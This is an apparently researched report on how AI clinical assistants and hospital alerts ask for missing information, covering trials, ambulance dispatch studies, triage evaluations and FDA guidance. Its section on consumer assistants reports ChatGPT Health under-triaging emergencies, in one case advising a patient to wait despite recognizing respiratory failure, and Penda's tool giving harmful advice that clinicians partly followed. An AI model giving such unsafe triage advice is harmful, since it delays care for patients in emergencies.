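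Consultations took an average of 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes in the control group. Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, and the specialists took 15 seconds to read each report. Including reading time, PreA saved the doctor about a minute per patient, but each patient spent over two more minutes in total. That may be worthwhile in hospitals where patients already wait for half an hour.

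The reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, as *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* points out, so the trial does not show that the histories themselves saved the time. Tao and colleagues compared the reports with the specialists' own notes and found disagreement in less than 6% of cases, but in many other cases the specialist had written nothing to compare the report with.

Google's system, AMIE, has had a smaller but more closely observed trial. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care visit. AMIE had no access to their records. It chooses its questions using a running list of possible diagnoses and information gaps. Its final list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and the first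 item was right in 56%.

A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. This is encouraging, but clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and there was no control group. Physicians also spoke up three times, once to check a patient's symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it placed a past operation in the future. A similar error about timing could lead an assistant to confuse old pain with new pain.

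The complaint in a patient's chart may not be what the patient wants to discuss. Two people had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to discuss a different topic, which the study excluded. A patient's answer also helps only if it reaches the person making the decision, and in 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, they reported that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit.

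### Record, then user, then patient

For most missing facts, the assistant should search the record first, including the imaging request, because this interrupts nobody. If it finds nothing current, it should ask the user, who is already in the conversation. The patient comes last, since someone usually has to go and find them. But the best place to start depends on the fact:

| Missing fact | Where to look first | Why |
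|---|---|---|
| Past bypass surgery | Record | An old note is still valid |
| Second troponin result | Laboratory system | Neither the radiologist nor the patient is likely to know it |
| Which artery is narrowed | Radiologist | The answer is on the images |
| Whether the pain is new or has changed | Notes from this episode, then the doctor who saw the patient | Older notes may be out of date |
| Whether symptoms persist despite the right drugs | Patient, or the doctor treating them | A prescription does not show whether the drug is working |

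The second step fails if the user has never met the patient, as is common in radiology. The assistant should then accept "unknown" and give a conditional answer.

A hospital could also consult the patient first by having someone ask about the pain at the scanner. In one study in Castillo and colleagues' review, the staff who took X-ray and ultrasound images added details of the patient's symptoms, including when they began. Radiologists judged the additions important in 173 of 250 cases. In another study, patients with abdominal pain filled in a questionnaire, which helped one radiologist identify the cause on seven more CT scans out of 100 and a second radiologist on four more. A question on the CCTA checklist about whether the pain is new or has changed would take seconds, and the radiologist would have the answer before looking at the images.

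Sometimes the patient can't answer because of sedation, confusion or a language barrier. A relative or the ambulance notes may help, but otherwise the assistant has to use its default.

When a patient uses the assistant at home, there may be no record to search, so the assistant has to ask the patient straight away. It may get only one chance, since 55% of the real health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues collected ended after a single exchange. The message that asks whether the pain is new or changing should therefore also explain when to call an ambulance.

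The sources may also contradict each other. For example, a clinic letter may describe stable angina while the patient reports that the pain changed last week. Both may be right if the doctor wrote the letter before the change. The assistant should show both statements with their dates and give the advice for acute pain until a clinician has checked.

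## What mandatory questions have done in hospital software

Clinicians in many hospitals order drugs, tests and scans through software that interrupts them when an order looks wrong or incomplete. An interruptive alert is a message, usually a pop-up window, that the clinician has to deal with before continuing. An override is when the clinician goes ahead despite the alert. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* distinguishes soft stops, which a prescriber can close without making a decision, from hard stops, which a prescriber can't get past without responding. A blocking question is a hard stop in this sense.

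Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, uses "hard stop" more strictly, to mean that the order cannot go through at all. With a "nearly hard stop", clinicians can still get the order through, but they first have to confirm that the patient needs it, and the hospital makes this step awkward on purpose. Requiring a click is quite different from blocking an order, so it matters which one a study tested.

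### A trial of a nearly hard stop

Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. The epidemiologist Brian Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions known to matter in practice, which made it a good candidate for a forceful alert. In 2006 he and his colleagues began a randomized trial with nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, at two Philadelphia hospitals. They published the results in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010.

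*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the alert worked. If a clinician in the intervention group ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, the software displayed a message that it could not process the order. To proceed, the clinician had to either phone the pharmacy or enter that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. Clinicians in the control group did not see this message. Instead, a pharmacist phoned them about the risk of bleeding, as was already the hospital's practice.

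The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the intervention group and in 20 of the 148 control group cases (13.5%) that would have triggered the alert. The adjusted odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert, although the share of cases with a reorder only halved, from 86.5% to 42.8%. The 10-minute limit may also overstate the alert's effect, because a pharmacist's phone call could easily come later.

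The university's ethics board at first doubted the trial was ethical, because the alert seemed so certain to work that the control group would miss out. After six months the board stopped the trial because of treatment delays in the intervention group. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

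Although there were 8,826 prescriptions, the alerts in the intervention group concerned only 52 patients. If all four patients whose treatment was delayed were among them, the alert delayed needed treatment for about 1 in 13. With such small numbers, the true share could be from about 2% to 19%.

The trial is strong evidence that blocking an order changes what clinicians prescribe. It also shows how a block can cause harm, by stopping an order that the patient needs. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 of its patients a year still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason. The researchers did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so we don't know whether it did more good than harm. Strom later said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use such alerts "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was a drug that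 causes birth defects, ordered for a pregnant woman.

### Reviews of hard stops, and the habit of overriding

A single trial of one drug pair can't show how hard stops perform in general, but Powers and colleagues systematically reviewed the studies of them in 2018. According to TechTarget, they concluded that hard stops have an important role but need careful design, continuous user involvement and a diligent search for possible harms. One study they reviewed attributed clinicians' acceptance of its hard stops to how rarely the stops appeared.

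A more recent review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, found that only interruptive alerts have support from randomized trials. The studies of passive alerts, which don't interrupt, all had positive results, but none was randomized. Still, interrupting people doesn't reliably work. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* found favorable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts meant to discourage such care.

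Clinicians override most of the alerts they see. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. The review of prescribing alerts cites an older range of 49 to 96% for drug safety alerts. According to the same review, many alerts were not clinically relevant, so an override is not necessarily a mistake.

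*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes alert fatigue, in which repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm. Even the forceful warfarin alert seems to have lost some of its effect over time. It worked best in its first three months, and the share of desired responses then steadily declined, though the two groups still differed at the end.

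These studies support including alert fatigue in the cost term of the asking rule, but they don't provide a figure for it. The warfarin alert lost some of its effect even though the 55 clinicians who triggered it saw an average of only three or four each. Repetition therefore can't fully explain the decline, and even a rarely asked question may become less effective over time.

Some alerts also go to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to check the drugs a patient was taking before admission. It was meant for the hospital team but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. An AI assistant could make a similar mistake by asking a radiologist about a patient's chest pain when only the doctor who ordered the scan knows the answer.

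### Questions that come before a scan

Imaging orders are a closer parallel to the Bonn question, because the software prompts clinicians to enter clinical facts, not just to reconsider. Under a 2014 US law, clinicians were to consult appropriate-use criteria before ordering CT, MRI and certain other scans for patients on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. According to *Improved Appropriateness of Advanced Diagnostic Imaging After Implementation of Clinical Decision Support*, the software had to document whether each order met the criteria, failed them or fell outside them.

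The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which run Medicare, had planned to make this a condition of payment from January 2020. Instead, the agency paused the program from January 2024 and rescinded its regulations, according to CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*. The billing company APS, in its *2024 Update* (2024), attributes the pause to the difficulty of reporting the consultations through insurance claims. The pause is therefore evidence that the paperwork was unworkable, but it doesn't show that the questions failed to improve the orders.

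The evidence on whether such software improves the orders themselves is mixed. *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* cites before-and-after studies in which scans judged likely to be inappropriate fell by 50 to 80% after hospitals introduced it. Randomized trials have found much smaller effects. *Beyond Imaging Overuse* describes one trial in which the share of appropriate CT and MRI orders rose from 77.0 to 80.1%, and another, called MIDAS, that found no significant effect on inappropriate requests. Hospitals often introduce training and other changes at the same time as the software, which could explain part of the larger drops.

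MIDAS also shows how a fixed list of answers can fail. Doctors had to choose the reason for the scan from a long menu of indications. *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging*, a paper by the trial's researchers, reports that 48% of nearly 129,000 requests received no appropriateness score. A major cause was that the menu lacked some indications, including, at first, most of those for following up a known cancer. Doctors also objected to giving an indication for routine scans such as CT angiography before a valve replacement. The question "stable or acute?" may not fit that case either.

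People who have to fill in a field sometimes enter whatever gets them to the next screen, which researchers call gaming. The trial in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries* placed four screens of questions before each ankle X-ray order, and an investigator checked for gaming by comparing the answers with the doctors' notes in 158 charts. According to *Association between radiological CDSS availability and quality of imaging referrals*, mandatory structured indications frustrate doctors without preventing gaming or improving referrals.

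One published estimate of wrong entries is fairly low. *Justification* cites a study that found errors in 4.2% of orders placed through such software for CT scans of the lung arteries, and notes that a mismatch with the record can be an honest mistake. In the invented category 3 example, the question about chest pain remained useful until about 29% of the answers were wrong. But a radiologist may well guess more often than the doctor who ordered the scan.

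### Interruptions graded by severity

Older alerts follow fixed rules, such as a list of drug pairs. A language model can read the whole note and judge how serious a problem is, so it should be able to interrupt less often. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has tested this in live care with a tool called AI Consult. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

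*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to 57 clinicians who had an AI tool with visits to 49 who did not, nearly 40,000 visits in all. When a clinician finished a field in the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checked the notes so far and returned a color. Green meant no concerns. Yellow appeared as a bell that the clinician could open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. A red alert was only a weak form of hard stop, because the clinician could acknowledge it and continue without changing anything.

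A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors.

| Type of error | First month | After coaching began | Visits per error avoided, after coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% fewer | 32% fewer | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 14% fewer | 10% fewer | 28 |
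| Diagnosis | 6% fewer | 16% fewer | 18 |
| Treatment | 4% fewer | 13% fewer | 14 |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians often didn't act on the red alerts. At the start, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the control group, where the tool ran but showed clinicians nothing. A pop-up that people have to acknowledge evidently doesn't do much by itself. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20%, while in the control group it stayed at 40%.

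The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. If the mean difference was similar, clinicians spent about 48 extra minutes for each treatment error avoided, though the tool also prevented other errors in that time. The extra time came mainly from visits where the tool ran many times. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were less likely to trigger a red alert in the first place (35% of visits, down from 45%), so they may have learned to supply what it checked for.

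These results warrant caution because OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and helped analyze it. The physicians also rated the notes, not the care itself, and the tool encouraged longer notes, so part of the improvement in history-taking may be better note-writing. A week later, patients treated with and without the tool were about equally likely to report that they weren't feeling better.

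### What Penda changed about its alerts

Designers of clarification prompts can perhaps learn more from Penda's adjustments than from the error rates, because some of the alerts were in effect requests for missing information. In early tests, the tool issued too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues considered the requests reasonable, but acting on all of them would have meant changing how the clinics recorded histories. Penda made the threshold more lenient for history but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, which affect almost every later decision. It also stopped the tool from requesting tests that the clinics could not perform.

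Penda also had to work out when to run the check. It first considered doing so when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Running the check at the end of each field gave clinicians feedback while they could still easily change their minds. An earlier version had no green mark, and clinicians sat waiting in case a warning was coming. An assistant that has nothing to ask should likewise make that clear by delivering the result.

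Some alerts failed to account for facts already in the notes. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Others mentioned alert fatigue and advice that kept changing.

Cases that staff reported for a safety review show the limits of alerts. A young adult in the control group with chest pain and a fast pulse died after the silent version of the tool generated several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs. In the other group, an infant with low oxygen died although the tool had issued red alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In some other cases, an alert could not have helped because nobody had entered the necessary details or the patient had left early.

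### A later trial with patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a version of the tool with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

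Diagnoses, treatment plans and notes were again better with the tool. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay in the earlier study is not inevitable. It is unclear from the trial why the two studies differed. The tool could have been faster, the clinicians more practiced, or the time measured differently.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of the cases. Even with good advice and a mandatory pop-up, the decision still depended mostly on habit, workload or the clinician's own judgment.

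Milder alerts can also be useful, even when they don't block anything. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who came to a Penda clinic with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted the clinical officer to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. One case is little evidence of how often this happens.

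### How far alerts resemble clarification prompts

Most of these alerts appear after a clinician has made a decision, and following them means admitting a mistake or redoing work. The Bonn question comes before the classification and the advice, so the radiologist has no decision to reverse. The radiologist has also asked for help, while drug alerts appear unrequested. Both differences suggest that radiologists would dismiss a clarification prompt less often than the 69 or 90% of the time that doctors override alerts, though no study in this group compares the two directly.

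Advice that clinicians must request may be less useful than one would hope, because they may not ask for it. Before AI Consult ran automatically, it was a button clinicians pressed when they wanted advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use grew from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, but that clinicians might skip it when a case seemed familiar. They warn that overconfidence can keep people from asking.

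Clinicians who pressed the button often did not act on the reply. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 such consultations. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice. This was often reasonable, since the reviewers found no safety concern in 63% of the original notes. More worryingly, 115 replies contained harmful advice, and clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 of those cases. When clinicians have asked for help, accepting the advice uncritically may be as much of a problem as dismissing it.

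Requiring an answer may also cause a different kind of harm in the Bonn assistant than blocking orders did in Philadelphia. The clinicians in Philadelphia could not easily prescribe without the ordering software, so the alert delayed treatment. A radiologist who doesn't want to answer the Bonn question can close the assistant and grade the scan by hand. The question is therefore less likely to delay care, unless the report can't be issued until it is answered, but radiologists are more likely to stop using the assistant. When an emergency department in Singapore offered doctors a separate program for choosing scans, only 11 of 23 used it, according to *Implementation science-guided rollout of a standalone radiology clinical decision support system*.

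The findings about irrelevant interruptions should carry over, because they depend on how people respond to repetition, not on when the message appears. The problem with forced answers should carry over too. A radiologist who has to choose between "stable" and "acute" without knowing which is right is much like a doctor whose reason for a scan is missing from the menu. The warfarin alert was deliberately inconvenient to bypass, to discourage a dangerous order. Not knowing a patient's symptoms isn't dangerous, so the assistant should make "unknown" and "no chest pain" as easy to enter as the other answers.

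Hospitals could also monitor for harm as the Philadelphia researchers did. The researchers specified in advance which delays would count as harm and checked for them every month. Those checks led to the trial ending early, though everyone had expected it to succeed. A hospital that keeps the Bonn question could check each month how many radiologists closed the assistant without answering, how many answered within a second or two, and whether a sample of the answers matched the emergency notes.

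## Questions in emergencies, where minutes count

When someone at home describes chest pain, an assistant may ask whether the pain is new, because the answer helps determine whether they should call an ambulance. It may ask a radiologist the same question about a CCTA report, but by then the patient has usually had an ECG and, if the pain is acute, troponin tests, and a clinical team is looking after them. Half a minute spent on a question at that point will rarely affect whether the patient survives.

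But the wait can be much longer than half a minute. A radiologist might submit the report, open the next scan and not notice that the assistant has asked a question instead of giving a category. At the end of a shift, the report could stay unfinished until morning while the emergency team waits for it. The most dangerous case is a complete blockage that may be new, for which the CAD-RADS advice in acute pain includes expedited angiography. The radiologist should phone the treating doctor about such a finding immediately, whether or not the assistant has finished.

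Normal results on earlier tests don't guarantee that a patient is still safe. The *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS* warns that patients can progress rapidly from unstable angina to a heart attack during their evaluation. Hospital staff can also be slow to recognize a heart attack in someone admitted for another reason. *Acute ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in Patients Hospitalized for Non‐Cardiac Conditions* cites a study at one hospital in which such patients waited a median of 41 minutes for an ECG, compared with 5 minutes for patients whose heart attack began outside the hospital.

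### Time targets and the effect of delay

The current US guideline, *2025 AHA/ACC/ACEP/NAEMSP/SCAI Guideline for Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Rao et al., 2025), recommends an ECG within 10 minutes of first medical contact, such as the arrival of an ambulance crew. If the ECG shows a heart attack with ST elevation, which usually means that a clot has completely blocked an artery, doctors should aim to reopen the artery with a balloon or stent within 90 minutes of first contact. Neither target includes the time a patient spends at home deciding whether to call, so an assistant could add an hour of delay without any hospital missing its target.

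*Association of Thrombus Aspiration With Time and Mortality* links delay to death in nearly 10,000 patients who had an artery reopened after this kind of heart attack:

| Time from first medical contact to treatment | Patients | Cardiovascular deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Under 60 minutes | 1,271 | 31 (2.4%) |
| 60 to 90 minutes | 2,825 | 81 (2.9%) |
| 90 to 120 minutes | 2,332 | 81 (3.5%) |
| Over 120 minutes | 3,548 | 168 (4.7%) |

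The patients were in a randomized trial of a way to remove clots, but the delays weren't assigned at random. Sicker patients may take longer to treat and also be more likely to die. After adjustment for other differences, a delay of over two hours was still associated with a 45% higher risk of death (confidence interval 18% to 79%).

These figures allow a crude estimate of the harm from delaying treatment to ask a question. If the fastest and slowest groups were 100 minutes apart on average, and delay caused the whole difference in deaths, each minute would add about one death per 4,400 patients with this type of heart attack. A 30-second exchange would add very little risk, but a question that sat unread for three hours would add about four deaths per 100 such patients.

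Some studies suggest much larger effects. *Impact of chest pain center quality control indicators on mortality risk* reports a 74% lower risk of death among heart attack patients who already had signs of heart failure when obtaining consent for the procedure took less than 20 minutes. The minutes saved can hardly account for all of that difference. Consent probably takes longer when patients are confused, alone or very ill.

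### An experiment with more time for questions

Ambulance services have tested on a large scale whether asking more questions is worth sending help later. In 2015, call handlers on England's emergency line, 999, had 60 seconds to assess most calls before the response time target started counting. Almost half of calls required a response within 8 minutes. To meet the target, services often sent vehicles before they knew what was wrong, sometimes several to one patient, and then cancelled some of them.

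Under a new approach called Dispatch on Disposition, services waited for a decision about what the patient needed before sending a vehicle, except in the most urgent calls. Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2*, describe the process:

1. The call handler asks three screening questions about consciousness and breathing. If the patient isn't breathing, or is unconscious with noisy breathing, a vehicle goes immediately.
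2. The caller describes what happened, and the handler picks the closest match from a list. Choking and drowning also trigger an immediate response.
3. For other calls, the handler can continue asking questions until 180 seconds after the start. If there is still no decision, a vehicle goes anyway.

The researchers compared four services that adopted this in October 2015 with four that had not yet done so, using weekly data from before and after the change. The table shows how results in the first four shifted relative to the other four.

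| | Most urgent calls | Other 8-minute calls | Less urgent calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles assigned per 100 incidents | 10 fewer | 6 fewer | 12 fewer |
| Median time from call to assigning a vehicle | 12 seconds longer | 60 seconds longer at first | 288 seconds longer |
| Median time from call to arrival | No change | No change | 149 seconds longer |
| Arrival time that 95% of responses met | Fell by 9 seconds a week | 167 seconds shorter, then fell by 8 seconds a week | No change |

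For the other 8-minute calls, services took a minute longer to assign a vehicle, but it typically arrived no later, and the longest waits became shorter. This was probably because fewer vehicles were on their way to patients who didn't need them. Turner and colleagues estimate that using the approach throughout England would avoid about 10,000 vehicle assignments a week. However, patients with less urgent problems waited longer, and the extra questions didn't increase the share of calls that staff resolved by phone.

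The share of these calls that met the 8-minute target also rose, by 6.6 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of a benefit because the clock could now start up to two minutes later. Turner and colleagues argue that the later start gave no advantage, since the vehicles also left later, but arrival times measured from the call don't depend on when the clock starts.

One service, in South West England, also tried limits of 240 and 300 seconds. The 240-second limit seemed to bring small further gains, while at 300 seconds some of the benefits began to reverse. In London and Yorkshire, more than 90% of urgent calls had reached a decision within 240 seconds anyway. NHS England (2017) recommended 240 seconds as the maximum for all ambulance services in England.

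The services reported no serious incidents that they attributed to the change. This is reassuring, but incident reports can miss harm, and the comparison between services covered their operations, not patients' survival. The screening questions also missed some cardiac arrests. In data from four services, 68% of the 4,913 cardiac arrests were in the immediate-response group, and another 124 were among the 91,823 calls that handlers had listed as chest pain or similar problems, about 1 in 740 of those calls.

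Well-chosen questions can save time. After London's service introduced the screening questions in January 2017, the average time to identify a possible cardiac arrest fell from 65 to 35 seconds, and the share identified early rose from 45 to 75%. The service in South Central England found that most of the urgent calls its screening missed fell under four descriptions, including breathing problems and seizures. It began sending vehicles immediately for those too, accepting that some patients would not need them.

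### How consumer assistants handle emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health assistant for the public, in January 2026. A month later, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than physicians thought necessary. They had tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The assistant also over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

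ChatGPT Health recognized classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But in one case that Digital Health Insights describes, it explained that the symptoms pointed to early respiratory failure and still advised the patient to wait. Playing down the symptoms raised the odds of a shift toward less urgent advice almost twelvefold, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

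The test could not show whether ChatGPT Health would have asked a useful question, because the prompt told it to choose one of four levels of urgency even if it would normally ask for clarification. The 52% also comes from only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic version of all 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. They varied whether the case was in its original wording or rewritten as a patient might put it, and whether the model had to answer with a letter or could reply freely, including with questions. On the four emergencies, the results were:

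| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with questions banned | 17% |
| Original | Free reply | 35% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style | Free reply | 50% |

So models did worse on these cases when they were free to ask questions, but nobody answered those questions. By a keyword search, 37% of the free replies to patient-style messages contained a direct question, and 60% recommended more urgent care only under some condition. A typical reply to one of the diabetes cases advised checking blood sugar and ketones now, being seen today, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The two language models that graded the replies were told to score only the main recommendation, so they often graded replies like this as recommending care within 24 to 48 hours.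 All the free replies to patient-style messages that counted as under-triage got that grade.

A physician who reviewed two such replies considered them safe and appropriate. But a patient who reads only "be seen today" could miss the most important instruction. Bean and colleagues found that people often choose the wrong course of action even when a model has the right information.

Requiring models to answer with a letter doesn't solve this, because it can also hide good advice. In a separate experiment with one asthma case, three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text replies but chose the matching letter in only 0 to 6 of 25 attempts. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest testing assistants with patients' answers scripted in advance, which would show whether the assistants' questions lead to better decisions. Until someone does this, the 50% figure is a poor estimate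 of how often patients would get unsafe advice from a full conversation.

### Acting first and asking in parallel

An assistant can recommend emergency care at once and ask its questions while help is on the way. Whether this is better than asking first depends on how likely an emergency is and how long the answer will take. Let *p* be the chance of an emergency, *h* the harm per minute of delay if it is one, and *t* the minutes until the answer arrives. Let *r* be the loss from starting an emergency response and then cancelling it when the answer shows it was unnecessary.

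Waiting for the answer has an expected loss of *pht*. Acting first has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*r*. If the answer settles the matter, the assistant should act first when

*t* > (1 − *p*)*r* / (*ph*)

The right-hand side is the longest wait worth accepting. With invented values of 2 for *h* and 5 for *r*, it falls quickly as an emergency becomes more likely:

| Chance of an emergency | Longest acceptable wait |
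|---|---|
| 1% | About 4 hours |
| 10% | 22.5 minutes |
| 50% | 2.5 minutes |
| 90% | 17 seconds |

An assistant should act on danger signs immediately and ask for missing information while doing so. A danger sign, such as chest pressure with sweating and fast breathing, makes an emergency so likely that almost no wait is acceptable. Without one, the assistant has limited time for a few questions. Dispatch on Disposition follows the same pattern, with a short screening, an immediate response to the worst signs and a time limit for everything else.

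A person in a chat may take a long time to answer a question or may never answer, so the assistant should put any instruction to call an ambulance in its first message, before its questions. Once the person has called, the assistant can ask when the pain started and what medicines they take, which may help the ambulance crew. It should stop asking if typing the answers would distract the person from the emergency operator.

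The same rule applies to a scan report that describes a blockage that may be new. The assistant should put the category and the need to call the treating doctor at the top, then ask about the pain. For other reports, a time limit on the question would prevent the overnight delay. If nobody answers within a few minutes, the assistant could give the category with the advice for acute pain and note that the type of pain is unknown.

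Hospitals shouldn't assume that a model with good diagnostic accuracy will act early enough on its own. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed 96 real cardiology admissions to seven AI systems, including the recent GPT-5.6 Sol, revealing the evidence in stages. In 55% of the cases where a system ended with an acceptable diagnosis, it had made at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. In most of these failures, the system omitted a time-critical action or reached a conclusion too early. A language model did the scoring, with physicians rating a sample to calibrate it, and no patients received the advice.

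### Vague discomfort in a low-risk person

The rule is harder to apply when the symptoms are new but mild. Suppose a healthy 25-year-old writes that their chest has felt "a bit odd" since last night. New chest discomfort is acute by definition, and the standard advice for acute chest pain is to call an ambulance, but a heart attack is very unlikely in this case. *Chest Pain Evaluation* notes that among people with low-risk chest pain, anxiety, depression and digestive disease are each about ten times as common as coronary disease.

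Sending everyone like this to hospital also does harm. Low-risk patients with acute chest pain don't benefit from stress tests or heart imaging in the following 30 days, and decision pathways that identify them can reduce admissions and unnecessary tests by up to 43%. Unnecessary trips also make other patients wait longer to be handed over at hospitals. English ambulance services lost 606,000 hours waiting for these handovers in 2016, according to Turner and colleagues.

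The message contains no danger sign, so the assistant has time to ask a few questions. It should first tell the person to call an ambulance if the discomfort feels heavy or tight, spreads to the arm or jaw, comes with sweating, breathlessness or faintness, or gets worse. Then it can ask what the discomfort feels like, whether it changes with position or breathing, and whether the person has heart disease or diabetes. Pain that is sharp, fleeting or affected by position is less likely to come from the heart. If the answers are reassuring, a same-day assessment with an ECG seems more sensible than an ambulance.

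In an invented example, 10 in 1,000 such people have a dangerous heart problem. Sending everyone by ambulance would mean 990 unnecessary trips. If the questions led the assistant to send 9 of the 10 and only 100 of the others, that would avoid 890 trips, but one person with a dangerous problem would have to rely on the same-day assessment. Whether this is acceptable depends on how soon that person gets an ECG and on how many of the others would come to harm from an unnecessary trip or from waiting for an ambulance.

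The best objection is that the assistant can't establish that someone is low-risk without a troponin test or an ECG. Women, older people and people with diabetes also more often have nausea, fatigue or breathlessness with their chest pain, so a mild description from them is less reassuring. The assistant can reasonably recommend less urgent care after reassuring answers, but it should not tell the person that their heart is fine. If the answers are unclear, it should recommend emergency care.

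The assistant should also be wary of reassurance from the person asking. Someone with vague discomfort may well add that it's "probably just stress", and in the ChatGPT Health test, playing down the symptoms was associated with much less urgent advice. Even when the person guesses at a cause, the assistant still needs to know whether they are sweating or short of breath.

### Time-critical software under the FDA's guidance

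US regulation also treats urgent decisions differently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as a medical device, but under a 2016 law, decision support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or signals. It must work with medical information such as symptoms and reports, support recommendations to a health care professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

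Under FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the criterion on independent review because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to check its reasoning. The agency is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which it expects to increase when action is urgent. FDA's previous guidance dealt with time-critical use under the criterion on recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and that it remains uncertain which decisions count as time-critical.

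*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) gives examples of which software the FDA intends to oversee. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that predicts a patient's long-term cardiovascular risk, if it meets the other criteria, but it does intend to oversee one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. Software that looks for possible heart attacks in ECG reports and blood results is also a device.

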